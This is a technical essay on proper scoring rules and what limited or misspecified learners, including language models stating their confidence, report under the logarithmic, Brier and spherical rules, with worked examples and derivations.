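# What limited and misspecified learners report under different proper scoring rules

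## Proper scoring rules and learners that cannot report the truth

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by turning the reported probability and the outcome into a payment or a penalty. The rule is proper if no report has a better expected grade than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Proper scoring rules began in meteorology, and economists now use them to find out what people believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, also mention two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open, which grades its members with the Brier rule, and Metaculus, which uses the logarithmic rule. Machine learning uses these formulas as training losses, and a program adjusts its parameters until its average penalty over many examples is as low as it can get it.

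The definition of propriety assumes a forecaster who can report any probability. Many learners, whether people, statistical models or neural networks, cannot do this because they may have too few parameters, see too little of the situation, or report only round numbers. The definition does not specify what such a learner will report instead, or whether that depends on which proper rule is used.

### One question, scored

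Suppose the true chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and a forecaster reports a probability q. The Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, gives a penalty of (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. A report of 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, so its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the lowest possible for any report. Reports of 0.5 and 0.9 both have an expected penalty of 0.25.

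Some sensible-looking formulas do not behave this way. One is the linear penalty, which is one minus the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the best strategy is to exaggerate. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that the linear rule also fails for continuous quantities, because forecasters score better by concentrating probability at the peaks of the distribution they believe.

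Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, describe scoring a forecast as a game against Nature. The player quotes a distribution, Nature reveals the outcome, and the player receives a penalty that depends on both. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, write that "honesty is the best policy" under a proper rule, meaning that the player minimizes the expected penalty by quoting the distribution they believe.

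### The three rules

With m possible outcomes, a report is a list of probabilities q = (q₁, …, qₘ) that add up to one. If outcome i happens, the three best-known strictly proper rules charge these penalties (lower is better, and a negative penalty is a payment):

- Logarithmic: −ln qᵢ
- Brier: Σⱼ (qⱼ − δᵢⱼ)², where δᵢⱼ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the rest. Multiplied out, this is 1 − 2qᵢ + Σⱼ qⱼ².
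- Spherical: −qᵢ / ‖q‖, where ‖q‖ = √(Σⱼ qⱼ²) is the length of the report taken as a vector.

The log penalty depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, a property called locality, while the Brier and spherical penalties depend on the whole report. If the first outcome happens, the reports (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both get a log penalty of 0.51, but the Brier penalty is 0.32 for the first report and 0.24 for the second, and the second also has the lower spherical penalty. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, give locality as the main reason log loss became the standard for training language models. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so nobody can sum over all of them to compute a Brier or spherical penalty for a whole text.

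The log rule is also the only one of the three whose penalty is unbounded. A report that gives probability zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 2 and the spherical penalty never exceeds 0.

For two outcomes, the general Brier formula gives exactly twice the penalty in the rain example. This difference is harmless because multiplying a rule by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, does not change the best report, as *The geometry of proper scoring rules* explains. These changes do alter the penalties, however, so raw penalties under different rules are not comparable.

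For a continuous quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, the learner reports a density q(y), a curve with total area one. If the value x occurs, the log penalty is −ln q(x) and the spherical penalty is −q(x) / √(∫ q(y)² dy). The Brier rule's counterpart is called the quadratic rule, and its penalty is ∫ q(y)² dy − 2q(x).

### What a wrong report costs

Write p for the true probabilities and S(p, q) for the expected penalty of reporting q, which is the penalty for each outcome weighted by that outcome's true probability. Adding and subtracting the penalty of an honest report gives

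S(p, q) = S(p, p) + [S(p, q) − S(p, p)].

The first term, S(p, p), is the entropy, the expected loss that even a perfect forecaster has because outcomes are uncertain. The term in brackets is the induced divergence, D(p, q), the extra expected loss from reporting q when the truth is p. For a proper rule, it is never negative. Expected loss is the sum of the two, and q does not affect the entropy, so a learner can lower its expected loss only by lowering the divergence.

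Each rule has its own divergence, and all three take a line or two to work out.

Under the log rule, the expected penalty is −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. Subtracting the honest forecaster's expected penalty, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, leaves Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It depends on ratios of probabilities, so reporting 0.1% for something with a true chance of 1% is a tenfold error, even though the difference is only 0.9 percentage points.

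For the Brier rule, the expected penalty is 1 − 2Σ pᵢqᵢ + Σ qᵢ². Completing the square turns this into (1 − Σ pᵢ²) + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)². The second sum is the divergence, which is the squared straight-line distance between the two lists. In the yes-or-no form the divergence is (p − q)², so the reports of 0.5 and 0.9, each 0.2 away from the truth, both have an expected penalty 0.04 higher than the honest report.

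The spherical rule's expected penalty is −Σ pᵢqᵢ / ‖q‖, which by the dot-product formula equals −‖p‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the true distribution p and the report q. An honest report has an angle of zero and an expected penalty of −‖p‖, so the divergence is ‖p‖(1 − cos θ). For a given p, the divergence depends only on the direction of q.

All three are Bregman divergences, which can be seen on a graph of the honest forecaster's expected reward (the entropy with its sign flipped) against the true probability. For a strictly proper rule, the curve is strictly convex, meaning that it bends upward everywhere. The divergence is the height of the curve above its tangent at the reported probability q, measured at the true probability p. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the same graph to recover the rule itself, since the tangent's heights at the two ends of the probability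 scale are the rewards for the two outcomes. Conversely, Gneiting and Raftery prove that any bounded, strictly convex curve generates a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many such rules. Ovcharov's *Proper Scoring Rules and Bregman Divergences* (2015) obtains the quadratic rule in this way from the squared length of the report, and the spherical rule from the length itself.

### When the truth is out of reach

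A learner's expressible reports are those it can produce with some setting of its parameters. Propriety guarantees a truthful report only if the truth is expressible. Otherwise, the learner is misspecified, and training pushes it toward the best expressible report, the one with the smallest induced divergence from the truth.

Dawid and Musio define a rule as proper relative to a family of distributions, and both the player's belief and the player's quote come from that family. The formal definition therefore assumes that the player can quote its belief. If the belief lies in the family but the permitted quotes are a smaller set, the definition no longer determines what the player should quote.

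A small case shows what can happen. Let the chance of rain be 70% again, and let the forecaster have only two phrases, "even odds" for 50% and "very likely" for 90%. The extra expected penalties are:

| Rule | Report 50% | Report 90% | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.082 | 0.154 | 50% |
| Brier (yes-or-no form) | 0.040 | 0.040 | tie |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.033 | 90% |

When the true probability is 70% but the forecaster has no phrase for it, the best available report differs under each of the three strictly proper rules. For yes-or-no questions, the difference comes from each rule's weight function, a curve that shows how heavily the rule counts errors around each probability. If the forecaster had a phrase for 70%, it would be the best report under all three rules, because its divergence from the truth would be zero under each.

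The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1971 that any criterion for telling scoring rules apart must "arise out of departures of actual subjects from the ideal". Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, quotes the remark and complains that earlier attempts to compare the rules had not followed it up. Later work on ranking rival forecasts supports Savage's view. A strictly proper rule always ranks the true distribution first if it is among the candidates, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes, but different rules can rank imperfect candidates differently. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) says that they often will. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the rankings can differ even with infinite data.

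In actual training, a learner sees only outcomes, not p, so it minimises its total penalty over a sample. Parry and colleagues show that this is the same as minimising the divergence from the sample's own frequencies, which approach the true ones as the sample grows. Waghmare and Ziegel add that in a small sample, different rules can lead a learner to different reports even when it can express the truth. A learner also usually answers many questions with one set of parameters. Training then lowers the average divergence over all of them, and a change that improves the report on one kind of case may worsen it on another.

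### Three sources of limitation

Missing information is the first reason a learner cannot report the truth. If half of all days carry a 90% chance of rain and half a 50% chance, a forecaster who has no barometer and cannot tell them apart must give the same number for both. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general result that the expected score under a strictly proper rule is best when the report equals the distribution of the outcome given what the learner can observe, which here means a 70% chance of rain. That is an honest and accurate summary of the forecaster's evidence, even though the true chance is not 70% on any day.

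A learner can also have all the information it needs but use a formula of the wrong shape. For example, a model that can only produce a single bell curve will misdescribe a temperature that ends up near either 5 degrees or 15, depending on whether a front arrives. *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues, 2020) fitted misspecified models to simulated and real data under a range of scoring rules, and found that the forecasts' performance depended on the combination of true process, model and rule.

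*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) separates these two faults by simulating forecasters who predict when something will fail. LowInfoLucy, ModInfoMuli and HighInfoHannah have increasing amounts of information, and each makes ideal use of it. PessimisticPenny and OptimisticOmar know everything Hannah knows but get the distribution wrong, Penny by predicting failures too early and Omar too late. The log rule ranked Hannah first, as it should, and Muli above Lucy. Under the improper linear rule, Penny had the best average score.

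The third source is a coarse output, as when language models state their confidence in words or numbers. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers a model ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. A model that thinks its answer is 62% likely to be right and one that thinks 69% must both say "Likely". A finer scale does not always bring finer reports. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the probabilities that two open-weight models gave to the numbers they might state on a scale from 0 to 100. Multiples of five received 92.4% of the probability on the leading candidates in LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen3-235B. On a scale from 0 to 20, the shares fell to 67.3% and 69.8%, although multiples of five make up between a fifth and a quarter of the whole numbers on either scale. These models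 can answer 73 but seldom do, which the paper attributes to how often round numbers occur in the training text. The limits on what a learner can express therefore include reports that are possible but rare, as well as those that are impossible.

A learner is capacity-limited if it is misspecified because it has too few parameters, too little information or too coarse an output. A learner whose output is too coarse may hold a belief of 70% but have no way to report it. The scoring rule then affects only which available phrase it reports instead, and a finer scale would fix the problem. A learner with too little evidence or too few parameters may never form the 70% belief at all. It needs better evidence or a better model, and changing the available phrases would not help. Machete similarly notes that a strictly proper rule gives human experts reason to state their best judgement, but that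 this judgement may itself be wrong.

It is hard to tell which of the two is happening in a language model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) took Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, and replaced its internal activity at the line break just after its answer with an average. This disrupted the confidence the model went on to state, so something that feeds the stated confidence is already in place before the model is asked for it. That is consistent with the model having a belief before it reports one, but the belief may not be about accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence follows a model's commitment to its answer more closely than it follows whether the answer is right. If so, a finer scale would give a more precise measure of commitment rather than of the chance that the answer is right.

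## When a limit changes the report and when it does not

With enough data, and under a few conditions, training brings a misspecified learner to the best report it can express, and the argument is the same for every strictly proper rule. If a learner lacks only information, as is true of a large class of learners, all strictly proper rules lead it to the same report, even though each rule has its own divergence.

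### Why training leads to the best expressible report

A learner with its parameters set to θ has an average penalty A(θ) on a sample of n cases and an expected penalty E(θ) over all the cases it might meet.

1. Fix one setting θ. As n grows, A(θ) approaches E(θ), by the law of large numbers.
2. The learner compares many settings, so A has to come close to E at all of them together. Suppose n is large enough that the two never differ by more than a small amount ε.
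3. Let θ̂ be the setting with the lowest average penalty on the sample and θ* the setting with the lowest expected penalty. Then E(θ̂) ≤ A(θ̂) + ε ≤ A(θ*) + ε ≤ E(θ*) + 2ε. The middle step holds because no setting beats θ̂ on the sample.
4. Draw a small neighbourhood around θ*, and suppose every setting outside it has an expected penalty at least g above the minimum. Once 2ε is smaller than g, θ̂ must lie inside the neighbourhood. More data make ε smaller, so the neighbourhood can shrink too.
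5. Since the entropy does not depend on θ, the setting with the lowest expected penalty also has the smallest average divergence, so θ* gives the best expressible report.

For example, when the true chance of rain is 70%, the best report under the log rule for the forecaster who has phrases only for 50% and 90% is 50%. In a sample of days, 50% has a lower average log penalty than 90% if fewer than 73.2% of the days were wet. After ten days, there is a 38% chance that eight or more were wet, which would lead the forecaster to choose 90% by mistake. After a thousand days, the chance of that mistake is about 1%.

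Step 2 requires more than step 1. A learner with a separate parameter for every case can memorise its sample and get a perfect average penalty whatever the truth is, so for that learner A and E never converge. Step 2 therefore needs a uniform law of large numbers, one that covers all the settings at once. Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, prove convergence for yes-or-no forecasts under any strictly proper rule. They assume that the parameters stay within a closed and bounded range, that the reports vary smoothly with them, that the process behind the cases does not change over time, and that cases far apart in time are nearly independent. They also require finite average penalties, which matters for the log rule because its penalties are unbounded. For the Brier and spherical rules, several of the technical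 conditions are unnecessary.

Statisticians worked out the log rule first, because minimising the log penalty is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a statistical model. The usual reference is White (1982), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. White shows that the fitted parameters converge to a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong, and interprets that limit as the setting with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. The limit need not be the true value of any particular parameter, and White warns that the standard significance tests are no longer valid. White credits the question to earlier, independent work by Peter Huber, who gave very general conditions for convergence, and Robert Berk, who took a Bayesian approach.

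A Bayesian learner keeps a weight on every hypothesis instead of searching for a best setting. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to each outcome. After n cases, a hypothesis's weight is its starting weight times e raised to minus its total log penalty. If one hypothesis has an average log penalty 0.1 lower than another, the odds in its favor grow by a factor of about 22,000 over a hundred cases. So Bayesian updating is a form of training under the log rule, even if nobody ever scores the learner. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the weight ends up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, out of those the learner started with. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian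 Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters and gave rates at which the weight gathers near those hypotheses.

### Where the argument breaks

Step 4 fails if two reports tie for best. In the rain example, 50% and 90% tie under the Brier rule, which is strictly proper. A forecaster trained under that rule settles on 90% if more than 70% of the sampled days were wet and on 50% if fewer were. However many days it sees, it settles on each about half the time. Strict propriety ensures a unique best report when the learner can express the truth, but it need not do so otherwise, so Elliott and colleagues' statement that it ensures a unique best setting is too broad. Step 3 still holds because it does not assume uniqueness, and the expected penalty still converges to the lowest one available.

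Berk found the same problem in Bayesian updating. More than one hypothesis may remain in the final set, and Berk gives an example in which the weights on them never settle. The two rain phrases can produce the same result. Each wet day multiplies the odds of "90%" against "50%" by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each dry day multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the true chance of rain is ln 5 / ln 9, about 73.2%, the average change in the logarithm of the odds is zero. The logarithm then swings further and further from zero in both directions, so the learner becomes nearly certain of one phrase, then of the other, and never settles. An exact tie like this is a coincidence, but near-ties are more common and can make the learner take a very long time to settle. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the weight does gather on a single hypothesis, and shows that exponential models,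 which include many textbook distributions, meet these conditions under mild assumptions.

The argument also assumes that the learner finds the setting with the lowest average penalty. Most training programs reduce the penalty step by step, and they can stop at a local optimum, a setting that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. How likely this is depends on the rule. A logistic model computes a number t and reports q = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If it reports 1% and the event happens, the log penalty falls at a rate of 0.99 per unit of t, while the Brier penalty falls at a rate of 2q(1 − q)² = 0.0196, about fifty times more slowly. The Brier penalty is therefore almost flat where the model is most badly wrong. For logistic regression, the average log penalty has no local optima that fall short of the best setting, but the average Brier penalty can. For a neural network, either penalty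 can have them.

Even a learner that finds the lowest point on its sample may have too little data, and misspecification can make the shortage worse. When a model contains the truth, its excess penalty (the expected penalty above that of the best expressible report) typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ten times the data cuts it to a tenth. Marsden, Duchi and Valiant (2021), in *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning*, asked what happens when the truth lies a small distance γ outside the model, where γ is the largest gap between the probabilities that the truth and the nearest model give to any event. For logistic regression under the log rule, they prove that the worst-case excess is at least a constant times the smaller of

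√(γK/n) and e^(2K/5)/n,

where K is the largest value that t can take. While n is small compared with an exponential function of K, the square-root term applies, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times the data. Only after that does the bound fall as 1/n.

The slow rate comes from the shape of the log penalty. Where a logistic model is confidently wrong, the penalty is close to a straight line in t, so the data determine which way to move t but give little information about how far. A small change in the share of cases that contradict the model can move the best value of t a long way, so the learner must estimate that share accurately to find the best setting. In linear regression with normally distributed errors, the penalty has the same curvature everywhere, and the exponential term disappears.

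For the quadratic rule, Marsden and colleagues state a bound of n^(−3/4) for logistic, geometric, Poisson and linear regression. It holds for any nonzero γ, however small, and cutting it tenfold takes about 22 times the data. They omit the formal proof as too tedious, but attribute the rate to the penalty no longer being convex in the parameters, which is the flatness described above. All these bounds concern the worst truth within distance γ, so they do not show that a typical model learns more slowly under the quadratic rule. They also apply only to learners that must answer from within their own model family. They still complicate experiments, because when two learners trained on the same finite sample under different rules give different reports, their best expressible reports may differ, or one learner may need more data to reach its best report.

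### When only information is missing

Suppose a learner cannot tell the cases in some group apart, but can report any number it likes for the group as a whole. The true probabilities of the N cases are p₁, …, p_N, and the learner must give them all the same report q. Let s₁(q) be the penalty if the event happens and s₀(q) the penalty if it does not. The expected penalty on case i is

pᵢ s₁(q) + (1 − pᵢ) s₀(q).

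Average this over the group, and write p̄ for the average of the true probabilities:

p̄ s₁(q) + (1 − p̄) s₀(q).

This is the expected penalty on a single case whose true probability is p̄. Under a strictly proper rule, it is lowest only at q = p̄. The proof uses no other property of the rule, so every strictly proper rule, including the log, Brier and spherical rules, leads to p̄. With more than two outcomes, the expected penalty is still a sum weighted by the true probabilities, and the same steps give the average distribution.

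Suppose a learner cannot distinguish between 100 cases, of which 90 have a true chance of 1% and 10 have a true chance of 50%. The expected number of events is 0.9 + 5 = 5.9, so the best report for every case is 5.9%. This holds even under the log rule, which severely penalizes low probabilities for events that then happen, because the expected penalty depends on the mixture only through its average. A hundred cases that each had a true chance of 5.9% would produce the same expected penalty for every possible report.

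Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005), in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor*, prove the result for predictions of any random quantity. Under every Bregman loss, the best prediction is the conditional average, meaning the average given what the learner observes. For an event coded as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, this average is the event's probability. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a loss function that always makes the conditional average the best prediction must be a Bregman loss. Agreement on the group average is therefore specific to proper rules. The improper linear penalty, for instance, would lead the learner in this example to report 0%.

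The rules do still differ on what the ignorance costs. For any report q, the average divergence over the group splits into two parts:

average of D(pᵢ, q) = average of D(pᵢ, p̄) + D(p̄, q).

The learner controls only the last term, and brings it to zero by reporting p̄. The other term is the added loss from being unable to tell the cases apart. Its size depends on the rule: in the example, it is about 0.022 under the binary Brier rule and 0.104 under the log rule. Since it does not contain q, it does not affect the report.

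Strictly proper rules also agree on small samples, because the same algebra holds with the observed frequency in place of p̄. A learner that has seen ten cases from a group, three of them positive, reports 30% under every such rule. That may be a poor estimate, but switching to another strictly proper rule will not change it.

The condition that the learner can report any number is essential. If the learner in the 5.9% example can report only 1% or 11%, its best report is 11% under the log rule but 1% under the Brier and spherical rules. Because of the missing information, the learner has to treat the 100 cases as a single question whose true answer is 5.9%, and it cannot report that answer on the coarse scale.

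### When the form is wrong

A learner may be able to tell its cases apart perfectly but have to use a formula that can't fit them all. A factory has two identical pumps. Half of the questions ask whether a particular pump will fail this year, and the other half ask whether both will. The learner assumes that the failures are independent, so if it reports r for one pump, it must report r² for both. In fact the pumps rarely fail in the same year, and the true chances are 50% for one pump and 1% for both. Setting r = 0.5 gets the single-pump question right but gives 25% for both pumps, while r = 0.1 gets the question about both right but gives only 10% for a single pump. The learner has to compromise, and the r it chooses depends on the scoring rule.

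Under the log rule, the expected penalty summed over the two questions is

−0.5 ln r − 0.5 ln(1 − r) − 0.01 ln r² − 0.99 ln(1 − r²).

At the minimum the slope is zero:

−0.5/r + 0.5/(1 − r) − 0.02/r + 1.98r/(1 − r²) = 0.

Multiplying by r(1 − r²) clears the fractions and gives −0.52(1 − r²) + 0.5r(1 + r) + 1.98r² = 0, which simplifies to

3r² + 0.5r − 0.52 = 0.

The positive solution is r = 0.341, so the learner reports about 34% for one pump and 12% for both.

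The Brier rule requires minimising the summed divergence (r − 0.5)² + (r² − 0.01)². Setting the slope to zero gives 2(r − 0.5) + 4r(r² − 0.01) = 0, or

2r³ + 0.98r − 0.5 = 0.

The only real solution is r = 0.390, which gives reports of about 39% and 15%. The equation for the spherical rule is more complicated, and a numerical search gives r = 0.417, for reports of about 42% and 17%.

Each of these compromises is best under its own rule and worse under the other two. The table gives the average divergence of each pair of reports. Numbers can be compared down a column but not across a row.

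| Reports (one pump, both pumps) | Logarithmic | Brier (yes-or-no form) | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34%, 12% | **0.071** | 0.0183 | 0.0202 |
| 39%, 15% | 0.075 | **0.0161** | 0.0152 |
| 42%, 17% | 0.082 | 0.0169 | **0.0144** |

More data would not make the three learners' reports agree. Each learner already gives the best report it can express, so the log and spherical learners would still differ by eight percentage points for a single pump.

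*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2014) makes the same distinction between the two kinds of limit for forecasts of averages, such as next year's expected inflation. If a model is correct for the information it uses, its best parameters are the same under every Bregman loss, even when it leaves out useful data. If the model's form is wrong, its best parameters may change with the loss. In the paper's example, a forecaster fits a straight line to a quantity that follows the square of a predictor X, where X has a mean and variance of 1. The best line under squared error has intercept 0 and slope 2. Under a Bregman loss that weighs errors more heavily where the forecast is low, the best line has intercept 0.75 and slope 1, and it fits the left side of the curve better. Under one that weighs errors more heavily where the forecast is high, the best line has intercept −3 and slope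 4.

If X instead has a mean of zero, the best line in Patton's example is flat and has the same height under every loss in the family. So the rule can matter when the model's form is wrong, but it doesn't always. Elliott and colleagues identify symmetry conditions under which a wrong yes-or-no model also gets the same parameters from different rules, though they think these conditions are unlikely to hold in practice. In a simpler case, a learner knows which pump question it is answering but must give the same number to both. Its best report is the average of 50% and 1%, or 25.5%, under every strictly proper rule. The proof for missing information applies here unchanged, because the learner must treat the two questions as one group.

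### Telling the two limits apart

We can test which kind of limit a trained learner has by grouping fresh cases according to what the learner can see, then comparing its report for each group with how often the event happened there. If the two agree in every group, up to sampling error, the learner lacks only information, and training it under another strictly proper rule would not change its reports. If they disagree, the learner's form is wrong or its training has not finished. The learner in the 5.9% example passes this test because 5.9% of the cases in its only group are positive. The pump learner fails under all three rules because it reports between 34% and 42% for an event that happens half the time.

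It is important to sort cases by input, because the usual calibration check sorts them by report and can miss errors that come from the form of the learner's model. The learner that answers 25.5% to both pump questions is perfectly calibrated, since the events it assigns that probability happen 25.5% of the time, yet it is far off on each question.

Sorting works poorly when there are many inputs and few cases in each group. *Models as Approximations* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) offers a test that needs no groups, which is to give some training cases more weight according to their inputs and fit the model again. A model of the right form has the same best parameters under any such weighting, whereas a model of the wrong form fits a compromise that changes with the weights. If questions about a single pump become nine times as common as questions about both, the best reports under the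 Brier rule move from 39% and 15% to 48% and 23%. The weights must depend only on things the learner can see. Giving extra weight to the hidden 50% cases in the 5.9% example would raise the group's average, and therefore the report, even though the model has the right form.

Buja and colleagues repeatedly refitted a model of homeless counts in a sample of Los Angeles census tracts, shifting the weight step by step from tracts with low values of a variable to tracts with high values. The fitted effect of a tract's minority share was negative when they favoured tracts where that share was low and positive when they favoured tracts where it was high, so the ordinary fit's single estimate had averaged over a change of sign. A change like this shows that the model's form is wrong, but they note that a stable estimate does not prove the form right. They also think it is more interesting to ask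 how a model is misspecified than whether it is, because misspecification is "nearly universal".

Real learners usually have both limits, partly because fixing one tends to cause the other. A learner with 20 yes-or-no inputs can distinguish more than a million groups. It will never see enough cases to estimate a separate number for each, so it has to share parameters between groups, which means assuming a form. Removing inputs does not restore the right form, and it can make a correct form wrong. Suppose a logistic model would be exactly right if it saw two inputs: a number x, and a coin that adds 2 to t or subtracts 2 from it. If the coin is hidden, the learner's target at each x becomes the average of two logistic curves, which is not a logistic curve. The value of t that matches this average rises by 0.53 per unit of x between x = 0 and x = 2, and by 0.84 between 2 and 4, while a logistic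 model allows only one slope. Hiding one input has therefore also given the learner the wrong form, so its report depends on the rule.

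## Yes-or-no questions: where each rule puts its accuracy

A learner whose formula has the wrong form must be inaccurate somewhere, and the scoring rule influences where. For yes-or-no questions, the rule's weight function w(c) fully describes this influence.

### The weight function

As before, s₁(q) is the penalty for reporting q if the event happens, and s₀(q) is the penalty if it does not. Suppose both change smoothly with q.

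1. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is p s₁(q) + (1 − p) s₀(q). Under a proper rule this is lowest at q = p, so its slope there is zero: p s₁′(p) + (1 − p) s₀′(p) = 0.
2. Dividing by p(1 − p) and rearranging gives −s₁′(p)/(1 − p) = s₀′(p)/p. Call this shared value w(p).
3. It follows that s₁′(q) = −(1 − q)w(q) and s₀′(q) = q w(q) at every q. The slope of the expected penalty at any report q is therefore −p(1 − q)w(q) + (1 − p)q w(q), which simplifies to (q − p)w(q).
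4. The induced divergence is zero at q = p and changes at this rate as q moves away. Adding up the slope along the way gives

D(p, q) = ∫ |c − p| w(c) dc, taken over all c between p and q.

The divergences of two proper rules can differ only if their curves w differ. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace a version of this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966). Conversely, almost any positive curve w produces a strictly proper rule, so choosing a rule for yes-or-no questions amounts to choosing a curve.

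The log rule's weight is 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. The Brier rule's weight is the constant 2. The spherical rule's weight is (1 − 2c + 2c²)^(−3/2), which is highest at 50%. Multiplying a rule by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks forecasts, so the table shows each weight relative to the same rule's weight at 50%.

| Probability c | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
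|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% or 75% | 1.3 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 10% or 90% | 2.8 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 1% or 99% | 25 | 1 | 0.36 |

Suppose the true chance is 90%, and compare reports of 95% and 85%. The integral for 95% runs from 90% to 95%, where the log weight rises from 11 to 21, while the integral for 85% runs from 85% to 90%, where the log weight is only between 8 and 11. Under the log rule, reporting 95% therefore loses 1.9 times as much expected score as reporting 85% (0.0207 against 0.0109). Under the Brier rule, both reports lose 0.0025. The spherical weight falls toward the end of the scale, so reporting 95% loses only 0.82 times as much as reporting 85%.

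These differences appear only in averages. Once the outcome of a single yes-or-no question is known, the report that gave that outcome the higher probability scores better, so all three rules rank any two reports in the same order, as Bickel (2007) notes in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*. The rules can disagree when scores are averaged over two or more outcomes, either because the outcome is still uncertain or because there are many questions.

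### A population of decision makers

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) also gives the weight function a practical meaning. A fisherman is deciding whether to stay in port. His loss is c if he stays in and no storm comes, and 1 − c if he sails into a storm, in units that make the two losses add up to one. If the chance of a storm is p, his expected loss is (1 − p)c from staying and p(1 − c) from sailing. Staying has the lower expected loss when p is above c, so c is his decision threshold.

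A fisherman who acts on a report q makes the wrong choice only when the threshold c lies between p and q. The loss is then the difference between the two average costs, |c − p|. In a population where w(c) describes how common each threshold is, these losses add up to the integral above, so the induced divergence is the population's total expected loss from acting on q instead of p.

In Elliott and colleagues' example, the fisherman stays in port when the chance of a storm is above 25%, and a restaurant owner cuts staff when it is above 75%. If the true chance is 40%, the fisherman should stay in port and the restaurant should keep its full staff. Both make the right choice if the report is 60%. If the report is 20%, which is equally far from the true chance, the fisherman goes to sea, at an expected loss of 0.15. The Brier rule gives the two reports the same penalty on average because its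 population of decision-makers has thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1.

The log rule's population has many people with extreme thresholds. Someone for whom a missed storm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 1%, and cares a great deal whether the report is 0.5% or 2%. The spherical rule's population has more people for whom the two mistakes are about equally bad. In these populations, a person with twice as much to lose counts as two people. All three populations are symmetric around 50%, and Elliott and colleagues see no obvious reason why that symmetry should suit forecasts in general.

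If everyone in the population has a threshold of 50%, the rule just counts wrong guesses. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because when the true probability is 70%, reports of 51% and 99% lead to the same decisions. A rule is strictly proper only if every interval of thresholds, however short, contains some of the population, so that any error in the report changes someone's decision.

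Schervish's result also applies to one person who does not yet know which decisions they will face. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines someone with a 30% belief in rain who may have to decide whether to take an umbrella, drive instead of walking, or accept a bet. Averaging the losses over the decisions this person expects to face produces a proper scoring rule. On this view, someone who expects many decisions with extreme thresholds has a practical reason to use the log rule, without having to settle which rule measures accuracy best in the abstract.

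The same representation shows when the choice of rule can change the ranking of two forecasters. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) plots each forecaster's average loss against the decision threshold in a graph called a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is lower at every threshold, that forecaster scores better on average under every proper rule. If the curves cross, which forecaster scores better depends on the rule.

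### Rounding to the nearest available report

A learner that can report only a or b, with a below b, should switch to b once the true probability p is high enough. By the slope formula in step 3, the expected loss from reporting b minus the expected loss from reporting a is ∫ (c − p)w(c) dc from a to b. This difference is zero, and the learner should switch, when p equals the average of the probabilities between a and b, weighted by w.

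| Available reports | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 10% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| 1% or 10% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 5% or 10% | 7.2% | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| 50% or 90% | 73.2% | 70.0% | 67.5% |

The Brier rule's switching point is always halfway between the two available reports. Between 1% and 10%, the log rule's weight is greatest near 1%, so its switching point is lower, at 4.0%. If the truth is 5%, the log learner therefore reports 10%, while the Brier and spherical learners report 1%. The last row shows why the forecaster who could say only "even odds" or "very likely" chose differently under each rule when the true chance of rain was 70%. That is below the log rule's switching point, so the forecaster said "even odds", and above the spherical rule's, so the forecaster said "very likely". It is exactly at the Brier rule's switching point, where the two reports score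 equally well on average.

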